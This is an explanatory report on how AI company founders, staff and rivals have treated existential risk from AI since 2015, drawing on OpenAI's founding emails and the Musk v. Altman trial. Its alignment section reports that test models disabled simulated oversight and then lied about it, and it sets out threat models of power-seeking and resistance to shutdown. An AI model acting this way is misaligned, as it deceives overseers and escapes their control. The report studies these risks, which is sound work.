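# Existential-risk concern inside AI companies: how leaders, employees and rival developers have received it since 2015

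## What existential-risk concern is, and three ways it has been read

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry. Existential-risk concern about artificial intelligence is the belief that AI could cause such an outcome, and that the chance is high enough to act on now. Since 2015 many founders and employees of the companies that build the most capable AI have said they hold this belief, and their colleagues, competitors and critics have disagreed about what to make of it.

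This report mostly concerns five companies. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, began as DeepMind, an independent London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Meta, which owns Facebook, has a large AI research arm, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has long treated fears of extinction as overblown. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, started xAI, which makes Grok, in 2023.

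### From capable machines to lost control

The argument starts from the companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* calls AGI a "slippery concept", and each company defines it differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined it as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. People most fear reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, so that progress speeds up and may outpace anyone's ability to check the results.

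The concern also extends to the goals such a system would have. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is hard because developers don't write a model's goals into its code. They reward some behaviour in training and then see how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this can go wrong. Developers can end up rewarding a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that got feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent walked past it to the old spot.

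A cleverer agent would probably work out that its makers cared about the coin, but knowing what somebody wants is different from wanting it too. This is the point of the orthogonality thesis, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states roughly as the claim that there is no intrinsic relationship between how intelligent a system is and what it ultimately aims at.

On this argument, such a system is a danger to everyone, rather than just a bad product, because of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, has more resources and can stop others from changing its goal. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) retells Bostrom's standard illustration, in which a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips, then much of the observable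 universe. The system has nothing against people, but they are made of useful material and might switch it off.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records versions of this argument 14 times among 12 speakers in the debate. Four speakers used a shorter argument that hardly mentions goals. They argued that a much more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so people could not control it, whatever it wanted.

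Philosophers attack the convergence step most. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is fairly sympathetic to the argument, but concedes that nobody has a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is less sympathetic. It argues that writers since Bostrom have shown, at most, that power would help an agent achieve its goals, and have then assumed that the agent will pursue power. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Speaking Mandarin would help many people with their plans, for example, but most of them never try to learn it.

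Evidence from actual systems is limited and changing fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a loss of control would require a system with the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Using evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities, though in laboratory tests models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cited recent cases of real AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. A month later, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still rated the full scenarios only weakly plausible, but recommended that governments keep watching for the component abilities.

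### What the concern leaves out

Most public argument about AI concerns harms other than existential risk. A hiring model that marks down women is biased, and its owner can withdraw it. A company that replaces its copywriters with a chatbot does so deliberately. A fraudster who clones a voice is misusing a tool that works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such harms separately from loss of control. The two sets of harms call for different remedies, which is why people who work on one often resent the attention given to the other.

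The boundary between existential-risk concern and concern about misuse is the least clear. If AI helped someone build a sufficiently destructive biological weapon, the result could be an existential catastrophe even if no AI system was misaligned. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that an AGI that obeyed its controllers perfectly would give them an unparalleled concentration of power, so even successful alignment would leave the world dependent on who they are. Company staff who talk about catastrophe often have both misuse and misalignment in mind. The loss-of-control argument still distinguishes their concern, since people worried about weapons long before AI companies existed.

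Insiders express this concern as p(doom), a person's subjective probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios collected a range of estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, says 99.99%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%, Musk around 20%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The concern extends beyond the companies. Field cites a survey of thousands of conference authors in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

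These figures deserve less weight than they get. Some people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control that everybody survives. Some assume that AGI arrives, while others include the chance that it doesn't. Most give no date, though Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate "is really just making a wild guess". A p(doom) figure is useful as a rough sign of how worried somebody is, but two people who give the same number may have very different views of the risk.

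### Where things stood at the start of 2015

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the idea before the companies existed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, brought it to a wide audience. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) page compares our possible future to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves, as ours might come to depend on machines. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called the book curious and dense, but it became a Times best-seller.

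The field behind the book was very small. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that two institutions did almost all AI safety work in 2014, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and that together they spent $1.75 million. Many of the people who took an interest came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Bostrom's institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many in the movement follow, had discussed the subject informally for several years before it published a review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, in August 2015. Many members of the movement later worked on AI risk, and critics have often used the connection to explain the concern away.

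A few AI founders already took existential risk seriously. On the first weekend of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a closed meeting in San Juan. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) as members of the organising committee. Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Legg sat on its panel. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, is in the group photograph.

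A public letter followed a week later. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), posted by a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, gives the text and the early signatories, including the DeepMind founders. The letter asks for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and never mentions extinction, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory feared. More than 5,000 people eventually signed, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Musk's $10 million for research grants, announced at about the same time, is a firmer sign of conviction. It was about three times AI Impacts' estimate of what the whole field spent in 2015.

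Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was blunter in a blog post that February, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. Ten months later he co-founded OpenAI, which intended to build superhuman machine intelligence.

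### Sincere, strategic, naive

Outsiders have explained that sort of behaviour in three ways.

On the sincere reading, the people who voice the concern believe it. They should then say much the same in private as in public, and some of them should give up pay or shares, lose jobs or hold back products because of it. Emails in which executives laughed about the danger would count heavily against this reading, as would ten years in which nobody gave up anything. Reporters who spend time with insiders tend to come away convinced that the concern is sincere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes people who spend their nights and weekends discussing with like-minded colleagues whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind.

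On the strategic reading, the concern serves the speaker's interests. If so, speakers should express more concern when it helps their business and less when it doesn't, and they should support rules that burden rivals. But "strategic" covers several accusations, and not all of them lead to the same predictions.

One way to read the concern is as advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, wrote that "fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch". Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI?* (2026) gives an example from GPT-4's official documentation, where OpenAI volunteered an alarming story about the model but left out the human prompts and interventions that had contributed to it.

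Another reading is that the concern serves as a distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, notes that even the nuclear industry always played its catastrophes down, and argues that AI executives play theirs up to draw politicians' attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms. The best evidence for this is the timing. Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and none of the executives who signed then paused. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* also argues that doomsday talk attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. This reading has trouble explaining why Altman and Musk were already alarmed in 2015, when there was no AI Act to distract from.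 Its defenders can reply that the belief came first and was used as a distraction later.

The last accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve incumbents and burden their rivals. This is hard to reconcile with the accusation of distraction, because a company trying to distract legislators wants fewer rules, while one seeking capture wants rules that it helps to write. A critic willing to use either accusation can read support for a bill as capture and opposition to it as hypocrisy, so nothing the company does would count against the theory. The strategic reading is worth testing only if critics specify beforehand which bills they expect a company to back.

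On the naive reading, the concern rests on a misunderstanding of AI, and it should fade as people learn how the systems work. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* takes the worried experts to be honest and asks how they could be wrong all the same. Part of its answer is that forecasters ought to start from base rates, and the base rate of human extinction is zero. (It would be. No species that had gone extinct could do the sum.)

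Field's survey of 111 AI experts comes closest to a direct test, and its results give both sides some support. The least worried respondents knew the least about safety research, and 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence. But the most worried were slightly less familiar with machine learning itself, as the naive reading predicts. Both results are weak evidence, because only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and the sample included about ten safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship that Field also belonged to. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already frightened have more reason to read the safety literature.

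These readings can be combined. Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* uses two at once, describing engineers who have read too much science fiction and executives who see a market in their fear. One person can also believe in the danger, profit from saying so, and be wrong about it. When a researcher gives up a salary by resigning, that is evidence that the belief is sincere but not that it is correct, since resigning over a mistaken belief would mean losing the same salary. Similarly, If Anyone Builds It's page *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, which accompanies a book on extinction from AI, points out that nobody can find out whether AI will kill people by arguing about executives' schemes.

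Altman's public statements alone fit all three readings, which shows how hard it is to choose between them in practice. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably humanity's greatest threat, and in 2023 he was still saying "We face existential risk". By April 2026, Olson observed, such talk had gone out of fashion and Altman and other executives were warning about jobs. That September Altman told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". A cynic would say he changes his message with the market. Someone who thinks the fear was always naive would say he learned better and then returned to it, and someone who thinks it sincere would say he revised his opinion as the technology changed.

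## How fear of Google's DeepMind led to OpenAI, 2015 to 2018

Altman and Musk's 2015 emails to each other, much of which became public after Musk sued Altman in 2024, are better evidence of their beliefs than anything they told the public. The emails show that both men already feared AI and decided to build it mostly because they expected Google to get there first.

Altman had first planned to write only about what people should do about superhuman AI in his blog posts that February. After showing drafts to a few readers, he found that he also needed to explain why people should fear it, so he added *Machine intelligence, part 1*. In an email of 25 May, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, "it would be good for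 someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-style pay if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

Altman may not have intended the parallel, but the Manhattan Project also began with the fear that a rival would build the bomb first, and that rival, Germany, turned out to be far from building one.

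A month later Altman sent details. The lab would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what was good for the world when it wasn't obvious. Musk answered, "Agree on all". In November, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit.

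None of this reads like marketing, since it was written in private. But the June email is more calculating in one passage. Altman already had a letter about AI regulation, and he proposed waiting until the lab was going to release it, with a message about the constraints the world needed "now that we are doing this". People who suspect regulatory capture can cite that passage, but it is a small point, and Altman still took the danger as seriously in private as he did on his blog.

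### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk had worried about Google for longer, and he got the worry from Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind. The Ringer (2026), drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, describes a retreat in 2012 at which Musk told Hassabis that people should colonise Mars in case disaster struck Earth. Hassabis replied that killer robots might be the disaster, and that an AI could follow people to Mars. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, according to *The control key* (2023), TIME's extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of him. He then put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on it.

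Elon Musk raised the risk from AI with Larry Page, the Google co-founder, at whose house he often stayed, but Page was dismissive. When Musk argued for safeguards at one of his own birthday parties, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life forms of the future. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider report of Musk's reply, which began, "Well, yes, I am pro-human". Musk has since testified, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", as quoted in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026).

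The dates make this account hard to accept. Isaacson puts the party in 2013, while Business Insider puts it at Musk's 44th birthday in 2015. Musk turned 44 on 28 June 2015, four days after he agreed to Altman's plan, so if Business Insider is right, the insult came too late to be the reason. If Isaacson is right, it could have been a reason, but more than two years passed before OpenAI existed. Musk and Page often argued about AI, and Musk may have remembered several evenings as one. In any case, Altman had named Google as the rival in his first email.

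Page has left others to tell his side. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* relays a Wall Street Journal essay about industry figures who don't mind if AI pushes humanity aside. The essay recounts a conversation from the book *Life 3.0*, in which Page argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that people should let the best minds win. If that account is fair, Page could have accepted Musk's whole forecast and still disagreed with him, because he didn't think the outcome would be so bad.

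### The race argument

Altman's email of 25 May contains most of an argument that AI companies have relied on ever since. The race argument is the claim that a careful developer should build dangerous AI because a less careful one otherwise will. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever any one group decides.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it first.
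3. The new group would be more careful than the current leader.
4. The new group has a real chance of finishing first.
5. The new group's entry won't add more danger than its care removes.

Therefore, the new group should try to build AGI.

Altman stated the first premise, implied the next three and didn't mention the fifth. Years later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave their reasons for still believing a version of the first. They wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, that the number of people trying to build it (which they had themselves added to) is "rapidly increasing", and that stopping them would take "something like a global surveillance regime".

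Whether the argument works depends heavily on the fifth premise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI built by Google's lab would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, while AGI built by a new, more careful lab would carry a 10% chance. Suppose also that the new lab has a 30% chance of finishing first.

| Invented case | Risk if Google finishes first | Risk if the new lab finishes first | Overall risk |
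|---|---|---|---|
| The new lab stays out | 20% | – | 20% |
| It enters and nobody speeds up | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| It enters and everybody hurries | 25% | 15% | 22% |

In the second case, the new lab lowers the risk by three percentage points. In the third, competition leads both labs to cut back on testing, which adds five points to the risk whichever lab wins, so the world would have been safer without the careful lab.

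More generally, let *p* be the new lab's chance of finishing first, *g* the risk if Google does, *n* the risk if the new lab does, and *h* the extra risk from hurrying. Without the new lab, the risk is *g*. With it, the risk is *pn* + (1 − *p*)*g* + *h*. Entering therefore lowers the risk only if *p*(*g* − *n*) is greater than *h*. With these numbers, *p*(*g* − *n*) is 0.3 × 10, so hurrying must add less than three points. Even if the new lab's AGI were perfectly safe, the limit would be only six points, because the lab has a 70% chance of losing, in which case it only adds the risk from hurrying.

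A defender of the argument could object that this ignores the good a lab might do by coming second, such as publishing safety research that the winner uses or showing that careful testing is affordable. The defender could also say that *h* shrinks as the field gets crowded, since a tenth lab presumably frightens the other nine less than a second lab frightens the first. I find the second point fairly plausible, but it supports later entrants more than OpenAI, which in 2015 was setting out to be DeepMind's main challenger. Founders also judge the third premise for themselves, and I doubt many conclude that they would be the reckless ones.

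### Did OpenAI make people hurry?

OpenAI's founders said at first that they didn't want a race. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, told Musk that he hoped to "enter the field as a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning". On 11 December, the day they announced the lab, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and suggested raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. By February 2016 Musk was writing that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

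That month he also advised his co-founders that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. In a race to build something that might kill everyone, overestimating competitors gives a company a reason to take unnecessary risks, though the advice is sensible for an ordinary business such as selling cars.

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out what the lab had to do "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It needed the best AI results every year, roughly eight times as many graphics processors, far more staff and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". None of these requirements was about safety. Sutskever presumably reasoned that a lab has to lead the field before its caution can make a difference.

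So OpenAI was in a hurry almost from the start, but it is less clear that its arrival made Google hurry. The rumoured counteroffers of higher pay to researchers suggest that DeepMind noticed its new rival, but they aren't evidence that it did less testing.

The emails also show the founders privately qualifying their public commitment to openness. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name the court papers conceal, warned Musk that giving AI research away might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he added, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup". This exchange is about the strongest support the emails give the strategic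 reading, but even here Sutskever was considering how an unscrupulous developer might misuse what OpenAI published.

Some of the founding team had also given up money. New researchers started on salaries of $175,000, which rose to $275,000 just after the launch. Brockman said one had turned down a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion by 2026. But nobody could have counted on that in 2015, so accepting lower pay is still decent evidence that the early staff meant what they said.

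### The fight over control in 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders, including Musk, had concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy, and they discussed turning OpenAI into a company. On 11 August its software beat top players in one-on-one matches of the video game *Dota 2*. Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

They then spent six weeks arguing about who would be in charge. Musk wanted more than half the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his share of the votes to fall to about a quarter once the board had sixteen members. He thought sixteen was a good number "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

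Sutskever and Brockman nearly agreed, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might become a dictator, so they thought it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become one.

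They had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had kept quiet about control because their own shares looked good enough.

Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough." He told them they could either do something on their own or stay a non-profit, and said he wouldn't fund them without a firm commitment. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", but eighteen months later he announced a for-profit arm.

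This email is the strongest evidence in the archive that the concern was sincere, at least for Sutskever and Brockman. They risked losing their main donor, and they admitted something they could easily have kept to themselves. The danger they describe is a person who owns a working machine, rather than a machine that destroys people, as in Altman's blog post. That makes it harder to argue for joining the race, because any founder who enters it to stop a dictator could also become one.

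OpenAI says Musk demanded control and left when he didn't get it. Musk testified that he never objected to a for-profit arm as long as its profits were limited. These accounts are more compatible than either side acknowledges, since Musk could have wanted a for-profit company under his own control and objected to one under Altman's.

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, proposed attaching the lab to Tesla as its "cash cow". Karpathy also came closer than anyone else in the emails to questioning the fifth premise. He wrote that OpenAI might be "making things worse" if it couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, because Google could copy every advance for free. Musk forwarded this and said Karpathy was "exactly right".

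Brockman was more hopeful. He told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. That period ended in January 2021, and nobody has solved safety yet. His prediction partly supports the charge of naivety, but he was naive in thinking the problem too easy, which isn't what critics of the concern usually mean.

### The "jackass" meeting

Musk left the board in February 2018 and explained why at a meeting of nearly all of OpenAI's 50 or 60 employees. The fullest account is testimony, reported by Piedmont Exedra, from Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had been a full-time employee for about two months and is now OpenAI's chief futurist. According to Achiam, Musk cited a conflict of interest, since Tesla would be hiring the same engineers, but also said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to go his own way to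 move faster.

Several safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race. Achiam then told Musk that racing to AGI was an "unsafe proposition", because so little was known about AGI that building it without first making sure it was safe would be reckless. "He snapped and called me a jackass," Achiam told the jury, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026).

At the next such meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety." According to The American Bazaar, the givers included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and David Luan. The jury heard about the trophy, but the court didn't admit it as evidence.

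Musk told the jury that he must have said it as a joke and that he doesn't yell at people. He added, according to The Ringer, that "you occasionally have to use strong language to get people to change their course". The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because if Musk was trying to steer Achiam away from caution, he meant what he said.

On cross-examination, Achiam agreed that his equity in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million. That is a good reason to discount his description of Altman and Brockman as deeply committed to safety. There is less reason to doubt the story about the meeting, because The New York Times had reported the insult in 2023 and Musk disputes only the tone.

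Achiam's objection also applied to his own employer, which had been trying to beat DeepMind for two years. Musk was proposing to do the same thing faster and somewhere else. By December he had given up on OpenAI. He wrote to the others that without a dramatic change its chance of being relevant to DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Musk didn't conclude that a new lab with no chance of catching DeepMind can't make anyone safer by winning, and that any hurry it causes only does harm. He was wrong about OpenAI's chances, though it did later raise billions of dollars.

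### What *Musk v. Altman* settled

Musk sued in 2024, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly by turning a non-profit into a business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to award up to $134 billion, which he said should go to OpenAI's charity rather than to him. OpenAI's lawyers attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes".

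Musk wanted to talk about extinction at trial, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers mostly didn't allow it. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, as quoted in Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). In the same exchange, she said that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". Sutskever and Brockman had told him much the same thing in 2017.

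By law, Musk had three years to sue, so the case depended on when he had known enough to do so. He said he had trusted OpenAI completely at first, then begun to have doubts, and become sure only after about 2022 that its leaders had stolen a charity. The record weakened this account. Altman had sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019, and when the news came out, Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

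On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to "dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The Decoder examined the verdict form and reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (*Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026), so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise.

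Musk said he would appeal. He wrote that nobody who followed the case could doubt that the defendants had stolen the charity, and that the only question was when they had done it. That goes too far, because the jury didn't find that OpenAI had stolen anything, though it didn't find that OpenAI had behaved well either. Swift (2026) reports in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that by late May Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase on antitrust claims.

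The emails and sworn testimony are better evidence of what the founders believed than the verdict is. Neither Altman nor Musk looked especially good in them. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) took the testimony as a sign that nobody who runs an AI company can easily claim to be more virtuous than the rest. Altman, who was still running OpenAI after its board had tried and failed to remove him, told the jury that the founders hadn't wanted any single person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

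### Musk's own laboratory

Musk has since used the race argument to justify his own AI company, with OpenAI in Google's place. He founded xAI five years after leaving OpenAI's board, and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* notes that he made it a for-profit company. Yet he told the same jury that OpenAI had been a non-profit because he was worried about safety and didn't want companies like Google to control the technology alone. He was never very attached to the non-profit structure, though. In November 2015 he had told Altman that an ordinary corporation with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better.

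The timing of xAI's founding is more damaging. OpenAI says xAI started in March 2023, the same month Musk joined the public call to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI is hardly a neutral source, but an email from an unrelated lawsuit over Twitter, published by Internal Tech Emails, supports its account. The email shows that on 15 May Musk was arranging for xAI to pay for purchases of graphics processors, which he called "necessary".

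Musk may have wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up. More charitably, he may have wanted everyone to pause but prepared in case they didn't, as he expected. He could easily have had both motives. But if OpenAI's date is right, he can't say that he built xAI because the others refused to pause, since he started before they had much chance to refuse.

Musk hasn't softened his warnings. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt suggested at the trial that AI might absorb human prejudices, Musk replied, "The biggest risk would be that AI kills us all." He offered Tesla's plans as a remedy, saying, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe." This is the third premise of the race argument, and he supported it only with his confidence in himself.

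CP24's *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* (2026) quotes the judge telling Musk's lawyer that it was "ironic that your client, despite these risks, is creating a company" in the same field. Musk responded to that sort of criticism by saying that there is nothing wrong with a for-profit company, so long as it doesn't start out as a charity. His response addresses the charge of hypocrisy about money but doesn't explain why another lab would make extinction less likely.

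Musk was also asked whether xAI had trained its Grok models on the output of OpenAI's models, and he said, "Partly." He acknowledged that xAI was for-profit but said little more about its status as a business. SpaceX, his rocket company, had recently bought xAI and was in the quiet period before a share offering. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that this let him avoid elaborating.

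## DeepMind's founders and their attempts to bind Google, 2014 to 2026

While OpenAI's founders worried that Demis Hassabis might become an AI dictator, Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founders were trying to stop the company's owner, Google, from having sole control of AGI. The DeepMind founders had begun trying before OpenAI existed, but they never succeeded.

### What the founders believed when they sold

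Shane Legg was the most openly worried about AI of DeepMind's founders. In June 2011 he answered a questionnaire on LessWrong, a forum where members had debated the dangers of AI for years. He ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said nobody had a good estimate.

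Hassabis took the danger seriously enough to alarm Musk in 2012, but he was also very hopeful about AGI, and still is. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he attributes his life's work to a conviction that AGI would be one of the most beneficial technologies ever if people built and deployed it responsibly.

Mustafa Suleyman disagreed with both of them, at least in public. He had helped organise the San Juan meeting in January 2015, but later that year he told a Bloomberg conference that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues", according to Business Insider's *Google*. He expected people to control AI as they control washing machines and tractors. In 2023, after he left, he called the subject "a completely bonkers distraction" and listed privacy, bias and facial recognition as more practical problems,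 Fortune (2023) reported.

Yet Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation for the safeguards, because Suleyman wanted them mainly out of distrust of what a large company would do with a powerful but obedient tool.

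In contrast to the founders, their first big investor, Peter Thiel, said in 2009 that what he feared most was superhuman AI taking too long to arrive. *DeepMind and Google*, a feature in the magazine 1843 based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, says that he put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million. When Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, he and the other early investors made a return of 5,000%.

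### The ethics board

Facebook had also wanted DeepMind, which gave the founders some leverage. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported at the time that Google had agreed to an ethics board as part of the purchase. *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists two further conditions: Google would never use the technology for military purposes or surveillance, and the laboratory would keep a good deal of independence.

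On paper the board was very powerful. The Economist reported in 2019 that the board would own any AGI that DeepMind built, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google would therefore have owned the company but not what might become its most valuable product. This large concession probably seemed minor in 2014, because most people in the industry thought AGI was decades away, if it was possible at all.

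The board met once, in 2015. Isaacson's biography of Musk reports that Page, Hassabis, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended the meeting, held at SpaceX, and that Musk came away thinking it was a sham. By December, Musk and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI, a competitor, so Google could hardly keep showing them DeepMind's plans. Any company that wants outsiders to supervise its AGI project will have a similar problem, because many of the people who know enough to do it would like to build AGI themselves.

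The board had another weakness. If its main power was to own AGI, it couldn't use that power until AGI existed, and Google could always have argued that a given system didn't qualify. Meanwhile the company was making ordinary decisions about staff, computing power and customers, and those decisions would determine how much effect any later veto could have.

Google never published the names of the board's members, although Suleyman promised in 2015 that "we will make it public in due course". According to 新智元, Google eventually replaced the board with its company-wide AI Principles, which date from 2018 and were a company policy that Google could rewrite.

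### Years of asking for independence

According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), DeepMind's leaders then sought a stronger safeguard, a separate legal structure similar to a non-profit's, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. A separate DeepMind could have refused to give Google a product, meet a release date or serve a military customer.

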